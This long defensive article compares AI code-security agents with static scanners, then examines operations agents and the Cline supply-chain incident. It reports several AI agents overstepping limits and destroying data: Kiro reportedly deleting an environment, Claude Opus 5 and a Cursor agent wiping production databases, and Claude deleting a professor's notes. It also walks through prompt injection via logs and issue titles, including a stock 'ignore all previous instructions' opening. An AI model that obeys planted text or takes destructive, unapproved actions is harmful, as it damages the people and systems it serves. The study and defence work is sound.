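OpenAI gives three reasons for not starting the agent with a scanner's report. First, a list of findings draws the agent towards places where the scanner has already looked. A small pilot experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) offers some support. One model judged 30 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its patched version. It judged 10 pairs correctly without help and 11 when also given facts from a static analyser. When the same facts were presented as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

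OpenAI's next reason is that findings contain assumptions about which data is trusted and which checks are adequate. An agent that starts from them may only confirm or dismiss each one instead of investigating the code. In their main experiment, Liu and Gao tested 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions and deliberately falsified some of the analyser's notes. When a note falsely listed a missing check as present, detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely listed a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

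This supports OpenAI's concern about hidden assumptions, but it is weaker evidence against starting from an ordinary scanner report, which consists mostly of alarms. A threat model could just as easily contain false assurances, such as a claim that the gateway has already authenticated every request. Liu and Gao did not test threat models, and they gave their models each function without the rest of the program. Still, their most promising remedy would be worth trying on a threat model. It used a separate model call to check each note against the code, then told the main audit which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. Instructing the model to be sceptical did not work reliably.

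The last reason is that if the agent starts with a scanner's findings, OpenAI can't easily tell which vulnerabilities the agent would have found without them. That matters much more to a developer trying to improve the agent than to a customer who wants as many defects found as possible. OpenAI could also measure the difference by running the agent once with the scanner's report and once without it.

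### The case for a scanner

A conventional scanner produces the same findings whenever it applies the same rules to the same code. A company can therefore run it on every proposed change and block any that breaks a rule, and the developer can see which rule. The rule suggested earlier for `exec` calls in MCP servers would keep working after people had forgotten the vulnerability that prompted it.

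OpenAI does not dispute this and describes Codex Security as a complement to static analysis tools, which it credits with "broad deterministic coverage". OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* suggests running the command-line version of Codex Security alongside a team's existing automated checks.

Codex Security would be a poor replacement for those checks. Copes, in *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, warns that a finding can disappear from a later report even though the bug is still there. A first scan can also take several hours, or days for a large repository, although later scans of new changes are usually faster. According to Vaughan's *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source*, the command-line version returns different exit codes for a scan with no serious findings and an incomplete scan, so a team can block a change if the scan crashed. But the team can't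 tell from the codes whether a second complete scan would have found something that the first one missed.

A scanner can also miss the same vulnerability every time. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) ran CodeQL on vulnerable versions of Java projects and studied the ten rules that produced the most false positives. These rules detected only seven of the 81 known vulnerabilities they should have covered. The rules were chosen for their false positives, so this is not a fair estimate for CodeQL as a whole. But a language model that only filtered these rules' findings could not have recovered any of the other 74.

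An agent running on a weak model may not do better than a scanner. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on a laptop and judged none of them fit to replace Bandit, a Python scanner. However, they treated Bandit's findings as the correct answers, so an agent that found a flaw Bandit had missed would have scored lower for it.

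### OpenAI's figures on noise

When OpenAI renamed the product in March 2026, it published three figures on noise, all comparing the tool with its earlier performance during the beta.

| OpenAI's figure | Baseline |
|---|---|
| 84% less noise | The first scans of one repository |
| Over 90% fewer findings with exaggerated severity | Earlier in the beta |
| False positive rate down by more than 50% | Earlier in the beta, across all repositories |

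None of these figures is a comparison with a scanner, and OpenAI did not give the actual false positive rate. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 10% to 5% both halve the rate, but a tool with a 40% rate would waste far more of a reviewer's time than one with a 5% rate.

OpenAI also reported that the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity issues. Critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits, which OpenAI presented as a sign that the tool produces little noise. A tool that missed most critical issues would also have a low percentage, so this figure can't show how accurate the findings are.

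### The current product and its coverage record

As of December 2026, Codex Security is still a research preview for some ChatGPT customers, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security*. These customers run cloud scans through a plugin called Daybreak Defense Factory, and OpenAI charges by the amount of text the models process. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI had published the command-line tool's code but kept access to the scanner restricted. The cloud version began continuously reviewing new commits in September, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*.

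Each command-line scan also leaves a file recording what it covered. According to Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI*, the file lists the areas reviewed, exclusions, postponed work, open questions, and whether coverage was complete, partial or unknown. If a deep scan reaches its spending limit but can still return results, OpenAI marks the scan's coverage as partial. OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* tells reviewers to check the version scanned and the areas covered before they read any findings.

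This is good advice because "complete" is easy to misread. Vaughan points out that it applies only to the areas selected for the scan. If the invented repository agent's team scanned only the harness folder, a complete result would not cover a deployment script kept elsewhere. Even within the harness, the record shows where the agent looked but doesn't prove that it understood everything there. The record would still help with formal acceptance, since the person who signs can see which parts of the code nobody has examined.

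### Precision and recall

Researchers who test filters usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of all real defects that the report includes.

Suppose the example repository agent has 12 defects. A scanner reports 100 findings, of which 10 are real, and misses the other two defects. The team tries two filters on the scanner's report.

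| Report | Findings | Real defects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 100 | 10 | 10/100 = 10% | 10/12 = 83% |
| Strict filter | 12 | 9 | 9/12 = 75% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Cautious filter | 40 | 10 | 10/40 = 25% | 10/12 = 83% |

The strict filter removes 87 of the 90 false alarms and loses one defect. If that defect is the shell injection in `run_tests`, which lets a stranger steal the deployment token, and the nine defects the filter keeps are minor faults in log messages, the team would be safer with the cautious filter, even with 28 more findings to read.

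The F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, can hide the problem. It treats every defect as equally important, so the strict filter scores 0.75 and the cautious one 0.38. A team should therefore also report recall separately for its most serious threats and have someone read a sample of the discarded findings, which nobody did in the Trend Micro scan of MCP servers.

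### Tests of language models as filters

In *QASecClaw*, Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026) report a large improvement from using a language model to filter a scanner's findings. Their system runs Semgrep, then gives the findings and source code to Qwen 3.5 Plus. If the model's reply is missing or malformed, the system keeps every finding in that batch. They tested it on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them deliberately vulnerable.

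| Measure | Semgrep alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 560 | 64 |
| Real vulnerabilities reported | 1,273 | 1,233 |
| Precision | 69.5% | 95.1% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 87.1% |

The filter discarded 40 of the 1,273 real vulnerabilities, which reduced recall by 3.1% in relative terms. Judging by the recall figures for each type of weakness, 33 of the 40 were trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes untrusted data with data that it treats as trusted. Semgrep had correctly reported 68 such violations, so the filter discarded almost half of them. Ameen and colleagues suggest that such cases may depend on an application's design and security policy, which the model could not infer from the code. A written threat model might have supplied some of that information, but they did not test one.

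The programs are also short and artificial, so the results may not carry over to real projects. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used the same benchmark but added two samples from real software. Between them, four scanners flagged 98.3% of the benchmark's harmless programs. One of these programs stores an attacker's text in a table under one name, then reads a fixed value stored under another. Two scanners could not tell the values apart and reported a command injection. The best combination of agent and model reduced the share still flagged to 6.3%.

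For the first real sample, Xiong and Zhang drew 50 CodeQL alerts from open-source Java projects. They tested three agents with three models from 2025. The rows below, all for the OpenHands agent, show how much the choice of model can matter.

| Model | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities discarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 (67.7%) | 2 of 19 |
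| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 (38.7%) | 0 of 19 |

The totals differ because the GPT-5 results cover only 48 alerts. GPT-5 removed the largest share of false alarms in the test, but it also discarded two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. One researcher labelled nearly all the alerts by hand, and changing a few labels would shift these percentages considerably.

The other sample contained 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects. Xiong and Zhang chose vulnerabilities whose fixes appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 with a different agent, SWE-agent, removed 21 of 22 false alarms and discarded only one of 28 correct alerts. Without an agent, the same model removed eight of the 22. Most of the improvement came from being able to open other files and continue over several steps. Some of the scanner rules flag unused code or suspicious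 comments, so a correct alert in this sample was not always a vulnerability an attacker could use.

Feiglin and Dar's benchmark produced much worse results. It contains 299 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and 2,438 presumed false positives from Semgrep, in 38 programming languages. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 16.9% and a recall of 58.2%. It kept roughly 1,030 findings, of which about 174 were real, and discarded the other 125 real vulnerabilities. Random selection would have given a precision of about 11%.

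The benchmark has weaknesses that make these figures hard to interpret. Feiglin and Dar did not check every presumed false positive, so some may be real flaws. The real vulnerabilities came from a public database, and Semgrep might never have reported them. A simple classifier trained to exploit differences between the two sources scored 0.26 on the benchmark's main measure, where guessing scores zero, while the best agent scored 0.148. A future agent could therefore score higher partly by recognising where a finding came from. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

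### Why the false alarms were false

Sajadi and colleagues examined 500 of CodeQL's false positives by hand, 50 from each of the ten rules.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| CodeQL missed a check or another limit on the data | 36.6% |
| The code was not exposed to attack, for example because it was a test | 29.4% |
| CodeQL did not account for who controlled the data or could see the output | 27.6% |
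| CodeQL misjudged whether the program released a lock | 5.0% |
| The operation was not dangerous in that context | 1.4% |

The second and third causes account for 57% of the sample, and both concern things a threat model should record. In one case, CodeQL correctly found that a web request could influence a file path in Apache Kylin, a data analysis system. The researchers called this a false positive because only administrators could make the request. If an agent could make the same request with an administrator's credentials after reading a stranger's text, the finding would be worth reviewing again.

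Because the samples are equal in size, rare alerts count as much as common ones. One of the ten rules, which flags user input in logs, produced more than half of the false positives, so the percentages don't describe a typical CodeQL report.

Sajadi and colleagues also tried changing the rules instead of filtering each report. Their changes removed 409 of the 500 false positives but only 15.8% of the findings in the full set, because many of the changes depended on details of particular projects. The changes also removed seven of CodeQL's 56 true findings. When two coding agents used these changes as templates, they adapted rules to new false positives in 56% and 62% of 50 tasks, compared with 28% without templates. A changed rule gives the same result on every run, and a reviewer can read it, but a mistake in it will hide the same defect every time.

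### What a direct comparison would measure

None of these studies compares an agent that starts from a threat model with one that filters a scanner's report. A fair test would give both the same language model, budget and version of the code. It would also include the scanner alone and an agent that receives both the threat model and the report, because combining them might work best.

The repositories should contain known vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ended, including injection flaws, checks that fail and missing permissions. A set of only injection flaws would favour the scanner. The tools may also find real defects that nobody has reported, so known vulnerabilities alone are not enough to measure recall. The researchers should pool the findings from all the arrangements and have reviewers judge them without knowing which arrangement produced each one.

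The main results would be:

- recall for each level of severity and type of defect
- the number of false reports and the hours that people spend on them
- the cost and time of a full scan and of a scan of one small change
- how much the findings vary when the researchers repeat the scan.

The test should also include a threat model with a plausible error, such as an unprotected input listed as trusted. Teams will make such errors, and an approach that needs a perfect threat model would be of little use to them. The quality of the proposed fixes needs a separate test.

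Until someone runs this comparison, a team that can run both the agent and the scanner should run them separately and then combine the findings. That way, the scanner's report can't lead the agent to overlook what the scanner missed, and the scanner can still block changes that break a fixed rule. If the agent finds a real defect that the scanner missed, the team can try to write a scanner rule that checks every later change for the same mistake.

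## Agents that operate production systems

Companies use operations agents to investigate alerts from live services, find the cause of a fault and repair it, for example by restarting a service, changing its settings or installing a different version. Scanners and code-reading agents look for defects in source code, but an operations agent can cause an outage even if the code has no defects, because it needs only a valid command and permission to issue it. Its mistakes can reach customers in seconds, whereas a coding agent's mistakes usually have to get through tests and review first.

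### Assets and boundaries

An online shop might use an agent to respond to alerts about its website. The agent reads telemetry, the records software produces about its own behaviour: logs (text entries about events), metrics (measurements such as the error rate) and traces (the path of a request through several services). It then changes the services by sending commands to the cloud provider's interface.

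| Asset | How the agent could damage it |
|---|---|
| Availability | It shuts down or misconfigures a service that customers are using |
| Production data | It deletes the orders database during a repair |
| Backups | It deletes them with the same credential, so nobody can undo the first mistake |
| Cloud credentials | It installs an attacker's software, which reads them |
| Accurate telemetry | It acts on a false log entry, or silences an alert without fixing the fault |

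*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a threat model for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across many machines. The assets it lists are the running services and their configuration, credentials, confidential data, the agent's memory and the audit trail. A team that copies this list should add backups and accurate telemetry, because an agent can lose backups or be misled by inaccurate telemetry without touching any of the listed assets.

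| Boundary | What crosses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public to monitored software | Requests from visitors | A visitor sends text meant for the agent |
| Monitored software to logs | Error messages that quote those requests | The company's own software records the visitor's text |
| Logs to agent | Telemetry that the agent asks for | The agent treats the text as a diagnosis |
| Agent to cloud interface | Commands | A permitted command has a harmful argument |
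| Agent to human approver | A diagnosis and a proposed change | The approver sees only the agent's version of events |
| Human approver to cloud interface | Permission for one change | The agent uses it for a different change |

Visitors choose some of the content in a company's logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the examples of file names, request parameters and the text a browser sends to identify itself, all of which a cloud provider should record faithfully. The paper therefore treats logs as untrusted input to any model that reads them. Reviewers can easily overlook this trust boundary because the company's own software writes the logs.

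Podala Narasimha's threat model also covers "benign failure", where the agent does harm without being attacked. Microsoft's format for a written threat includes an attacker, so a team using it for benign failures should allow "none" as the attacker.

### False diagnoses in the logs

Anyone who can use a website can usually put text in its logs. When a request fails, the software often records part of what the visitor sent, such as an unknown username or the address of a missing page, to help engineers find the fault. An attacker can deliberately send failing requests that contain a false explanation of the failure and a harmful repair. Enough failed requests may also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

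*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) automates this attack and tests it on three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel reservation system. ("AIOps" means AI for IT operations.) The attacking program had no inside knowledge of the applications or the agents. It tried to get the agent to adopt one of three harmful repairs: adding an attacker's software source, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting.

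The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran every combination of application, agent, model and repair five times, for 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

| Part of the test | Attack success rate |
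|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, software source 88%, security setting 88% |
| All trials | 90% |

The 90% success rate measures what the agents proposed, not how many systems an attacker took over. If a person applies the repairs, they could still refuse. But Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, to the false diagnosis. An approver who checked those details would find them correct and might trust the rest.

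The attack was least effective on the hotel system because a visitor could influence only its traces, which recorded web addresses, and URL encoding garbled the planted text. A team can therefore learn a good deal about its exposure by listing which fields a visitor can fill and what form the text arrives in.

Familiar prompt injections all failed when the researchers used them in place of the false diagnosis. They tried ten stock openings, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, three times each on the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct. In just over half of the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. A false diagnosis is harder to spot because it looks like the answer the agent was asked to find. Two commercial-grade detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, caught none of the false diagnoses, and a third, DataSentinel, caught 15%.

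### Removing visitors' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the visitor's text before the agent reads the telemetry. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a program sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application it can find.
2. It searches the telemetry for the marker, which reveals the fields that outsiders can fill.
3. A language model writes patterns that recognise those entries and pick out the untrusted fields, and the program tests each pattern.
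4. When the agent later asks for telemetry, the defence replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused several errors.

Engineers can still read the original logs. With the defence in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. The researchers also gave a Flash agent 12 ordinary tasks, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it.

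That is a small loss, but the 12 tasks involved only two faults, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and neither depends on what a customer typed. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the checkout page, an agent that saw only "User#12" could have trouble finding the cause. The defence also misses any field that the first step did not reach, and a new release may add such fields. The team should therefore repeat the setup when the application's logging changes. Other sources, such as support tickets and malicious tools, need their own protections.

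### Later tests with cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a similar attack on eight models. Shah placed hostile text in prepared cloud logs and error reports instead of attacking a running application. The agent could request any command, but the harness intercepted commands that would have changed something. Each model had five trials with each of 32 hostile texts and 10 harmless controls. The table shows results for four of the models, under a prompt that allowed them to investigate and fix problems.

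| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

This supports the earlier finding that text in logs can steer an agent, but the rates are not comparable. Shah counted a planted command only if the agent copied it exactly, while Pasquini and colleagues accepted any proposal with the same meaning. Developers have since released newer models, so neither set of rates is a reliable guide to agents in use now.

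Telling the agent to report its findings without executing fixes reduced how often it issued the planted command, to below 2% of trials for seven of the eight models. The eighth, Llama, still issued it in 30% of trials. Shah recommends limiting the agent's tools as well, because an agent with no tool for making changes could not have issued the command.

Asking one agent to summarise logs for another doesn't solve the problem either. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that summarising was the riskiest task for models that read security logs. Text that misrepresented the surrounding events succeeded 96% of the time without defences and 38% of the time when they restricted the form of the output. Podala Narasimha's design separates a reader, which sees raw logs, from a planner, which proposes changes. This keeps raw instructions away from the planner, but the summary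 can still contain a false diagnosis.

### Harm without an attacker

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after hostile ones. Some of the harmless logs described incidents that engineers had already resolved and listed the steps they had taken. Shah included these to see whether an agent would repeat those steps. With only 50 trials per model, the rates are uncertain, but a defence that removes every hostile sentence would not have prevented the dangerous commands that followed harmless logs.

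*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes two other ways this can happen. An agent may confuse production with staging (a rehearsal copy of the system) because their names are similar, or it may act on outdated measurements. In a July incident similar to the first, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data.

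Agents can also keep changing a system without repairing it. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, 44 of one ReAct agent's 46 actions were on faults that were never repaired. Nearly half of the actions of two other agents did not target a live fault. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in the database behind it. The proposed remedy is to limit the number of changes an agent can make to each service and have a person take over once it reaches the limit.

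### The AWS interruption and Kiro

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a service interruption while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The dispute over the cause of the interruption began early in 2026, when the Financial Times published *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

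| Question | Financial Times report | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| What did Kiro do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The rebuttal does not mention a deletion |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let an AI tool make changes | User error, namely a misconfigured role |
| Did a second person approve the change? | No | The rebuttal does not address this, but AWS later made peer review mandatory |
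| Was there a second incident at AWS? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer, an earlier AI tool | No |

Both sides agree that the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The interruption was in mainland China, and Amazon says it affected a single region. Amazon also accepts that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that an AI tool was involved, though it calls the tool's involvement a coincidence. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident took place elsewhere in Amazon.

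Four unnamed people are the source for the 13-hour figure and for the decision to delete the environment. Amazon has an internal review of the incident, but the public accounts do not include the role's permissions, Kiro's commands or any record of approval, and these details would settle most of the dispute.

If Amazon is right, the threat model should treat the role as the main weakness. A person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same interruption, so the remedy is to narrow the role and check it regularly. A review of the role might miss another threat described in the press account, where employees said AWS gave AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. A company may give an experienced engineer broad permissions because it trusts that person's judgment, but an agent that receives those permissions doesn't have the engineer's judgment.

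The two explanations are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent, if the report is correct, chose it. Blaming user error doesn't remove either cause. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention. If both statements are true, somebody had probably switched the requests off or approved the actions in advance, and a reviewer should find out whether either is still possible.

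A read-only agent can also contribute to an outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Amazon attributed one incident on its retail website to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, so limiting the agent's permissions would not have prevented the incident. Amazon said that none of the incidents under discussion involved AI-written code.

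### Five protections against one deletion

Suppose the shop's agent investigates failed orders and decides to delete and recreate the production environment, including the orders database. The shop could prevent the deletion at several points.

**Separate credentials.** The agent should diagnose faults with a read-only credential, and a separate program should hold the credential for making changes, so that the agent cannot delete anything while investigating. *AOI* (2026) splits an operations agent this way and reports a higher success rate on AIOpsLab, the benchmark that Pasquini and colleagues used, even without extra training. This suggests that the split need not make an agent less useful, but the split adds little safety if the second program carries out every request it receives.

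The credential an agent uses to make changes should allow the repairs the organization expects, such as a restart, but not the deletion of databases. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions are too coarse for some of these limits. For example, they can let an agent change the number of running copies of a service, but they can't stop it from choosing zero. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a rule on the Kubernetes server that inspects each request and rejects deletions and reductions to zero.

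The sample rule applies only to accounts in the agents' own namespace, a named division of the system. In the recommended design, the agent cannot reach the server directly, and separate tool programs make the calls from their own accounts. The rule would not cover those calls unless the team added the tools' accounts, as the paper's full architecture does. The rule also covers only two kinds of running service, so the shop would need other rules for its stored data and any database outside Kubernetes.

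Before making a change, the system should show a preview that lists exactly what it would delete, create or alter. If an action described as "Recreate the environment" would delete the orders database, the preview would show that. Podala Narasimha recommends pairing every tool that makes a change with one that only proposes it. The preview may be out of date if the production system changes before the command runs, so the shop should generate it again just before running the command and stop if the two previews differ.

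**Independent approval.** Someone other than the engineer who started the agent should approve the change. Podala Narasimha's design shows the approver the preview, the exact command and the reason for it. The approval expires and is valid only for that command with those arguments, so the agent can't get approval to restart one service and use it to delete another. The approver should also check some evidence that did not pass through the agent, because an agent can present a false diagnosis convincingly. Approvers are less likely to review requests carefully when they are frequent. Podala Narasimha would give the agent no permission for production deletions.

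The shop needs a copy of its data that none of the agent's credentials can delete, in case the other protections fail. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent at the startup PocketOS that deleted both the production database and its backups. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. The shop should keep backups in a separate cloud account and set a retention period that the agent's administrators cannot shorten. With one backup a day, it could still lose almost a day of orders.

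### What a scanner can check

Many companies define their cloud systems in configuration files, which a scanner can read much as it reads code. The scanner can find an overly broad permission or a missing protection, but it cannot show how the running system will respond.

| Protection | What a scanner can check | What needs a live test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Whether the diagnosis role can change anything | Whether the agent can find another credential on its machine |
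| Narrow permissions | Delete permissions, and rules that omit an account | Whether the server refuses a deletion from every account the tools use |
| Preview | Whether the release process includes one | Whether the preview matches what the command does |
| Independent approval | Whether the rules require a second person | Whether the system rejects an expired approval or a changed argument |
| Backups | Whether they have a retention lock and a separate account | Whether the agent's credentials can delete them, and whether the team can restore the data |

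A scanner might have found the role behind the AWS interruption if the role was defined in a file the scanner could read and someone had written down the permissions it was supposed to have. The scanner would have missed a permission that an administrator added by hand in the cloud provider's control panel. The team can find such a permission only by querying the live account and comparing the result with the files.

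The team should run the destructive tests on a copy of the system with dummy data, using the same roles and rules as in production. As with the shell flaw in the repository agent, it should send the forbidden commands directly instead of asking the model to issue them. The restore test should end with the shop taking an order from the recovered database, because a backup can finish without errors and still lack a table or a key that the shop needs.

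## An incomplete fix at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. Developers use it as an editor extension or as a command-line program, which the company distributes through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program, using a token that Cline thought it had revoked eight days earlier. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) cover most of what happened. The second is by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the original flaw.

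### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent to its public repository to sort and answer new issues. The agent ran on GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, called workflows, when chosen events occur in a repository. The workflow pasted each new issue's title into a prompt for Claude and gave Claude a shell, tools for writing files and access to the web. The workflow's settings let any GitHub user start it.

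This was close to the design of the invented repository agent, except that Cline's agent held no publishing token. Another workflow in the same repository held the token and published a test version of Cline every night. The two workflows shared a build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded libraries and other files so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. An attacker could use the cache to get from one workflow to the other.

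| Step | What crosses | Why the existing limits did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title to agent | A stranger's text | The workflow accepted issues from every GitHub user |
| Agent to shell | A command that the stranger chose | The shell needed no permission from GitHub to run programs |
| Triage job to shared cache | Altered copies of libraries | Jobs cannot overwrite cached files, but an attacker could force GitHub to discard them |
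| Shared cache to nightly release job | The altered code, which then runs | The release job used cached files without checking who had stored them |
| Release job to attacker | Tokens for npm and two extension marketplaces | The nightly tokens could also publish production releases |

Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. Attacking through the cache had only recently become easy. When a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub discards the least recently used files. It did this once a day until November 2025, when it began doing so immediately, which let an attacker replace the genuine files within minutes. A team that had assessed this risk in October would have needed to reassess it a month later, even if its own code had not changed.

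Neither account proves that the thief took this route. Cline describes what an attacker could have done, and Khan only presumes that the person behind the release exploited the same flaw. He found failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like traces of a cache attack, but he could not tell whether any such attack had started with the triage agent.

### Why limited permissions did not protect the tokens

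Cline had restricted the triage workflow so that it could read the repository's code and edit issues but could not push code. That restriction seems to have worked, since Cline later found no unauthorised changes to its source code.

Access to the cache was separate. Until June 2026, every workflow event came with a token that could read and write the cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Whether workflows share a cache depends on the branch they run on, "not on the identity of the workflow or job", according to GitHub's *Dependency caching*. Both of Cline's workflows ran on the default branch, so they shared a cache. The triage workflow did not use caching, but it could still write to the cache.

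A reviewer who drew a data flow diagram from the two workflow files could easily have left out any connection between them. The diagram needs to show the cache as a data store, with a flow from every job that can write to it and a trust boundary where the release job reads from it.

The nightly tokens could also publish production releases, even though Cline had separate workflows for the two. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, where Cline publishes its editor extension, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for nightly and production releases. On npm, where a token can be limited to one package, Cline used the same package for both. Cline told Khan that production releases had required a maintainer's approval. But that approval was part of Cline's own release process, and someone with a stolen token could bypass it by uploading a package directly to the registry.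 Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a different name, with an account that cannot publish production releases.

GitHub has since closed the route through the cache for workflows like Cline's. Workflows that outsiders can trigger now get only read access to the default branch's cache. Scheduled workflows can still write to it, so an agent that runs every night and reads the day's new issues would take in the same text from strangers and could still poison the cache. The team would need to restrict that agent, for example with `cache-mode`, a newer GitHub setting for limiting a single workflow or job.

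### From the report to the correction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by e-mail |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries a developer, the chief executive and the security address again, and gets only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing credentials, but it deletes the wrong npm token |
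| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that stolen npm and OpenVSX credentials still work, and he passes this on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 with the old npm token |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and soon afterwards marks 2.3.0 as deprecated. It revokes the correct token |

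Cline took only half an hour to remove the workflow, but did so 39 days after Khan's first report. The suspicious failures in the nightly jobs occurred during that delay. If they were signs of the theft, a prompt response in January would have prevented it.

Cline also had a second chance to stop the unauthorised release. The anonymous message of 10 February might have been a bluff, but Cline could have checked by testing the old tokens. Cline's security partner, Snyk, reports in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that Cline replaced its credentials again on 11 February. However, Cline later confirmed in a correction that the stolen npm token had remained active. Cline says that it properly replaced the OpenVSX token on 9 February and found no unauthorised releases on OpenVSX.

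### Why the management page showed no active tokens

After deleting the npm token on 9 February, Cline checked its work on npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not cover the stolen one.

Cline does not explain why the token was missing from the page. The likely reason is that it belonged to a user account and the page listed only the organisation's own tokens. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that a user account named `clinebotorg` published version 2.3.0. If the token belonged to that account, its absence from an accurate page would not show that it had stopped working.

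A team can avoid this mistake by testing the credential itself:

1. Identify the exact token that the release job used and record its fingerprint, a short value that identifies a secret without revealing it.
2. Use the token for a harmless request, such as asking npm which account it belongs to. The request should succeed, because otherwise a later failure might have some other cause.
3. Revoke the token with the matching fingerprint.
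4. Send the same request again, and make sure that npm rejects it.

GitHub does not display a secret again after someone stores it, so if the team overwrites the old token before testing whether it was revoked, it may lose its only copy while the thief still has one. The team can run the test from a separate workflow that uses no cached files. Cline now requires its staff to test revocation or match fingerprints instead of relying on a management page.

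### The parts of a complete fix

A complete fix had seven parts, and Cline finished them at different times.

| Part | When Cline did it | Evidence that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Close the entry point | 9 February | No workflow passes strangers' text to an agent with a shell |
| Remove the shared cache | 9 February | No job with publishing credentials uses cached files |
| Revoke every exposed credential | 9 February for the marketplaces, 17 February for npm | Each secret that the affected jobs could read has a matching revocation |
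| Test the revocation | Not properly on 9 February; required since the unauthorised release | The service rejects each old credential |
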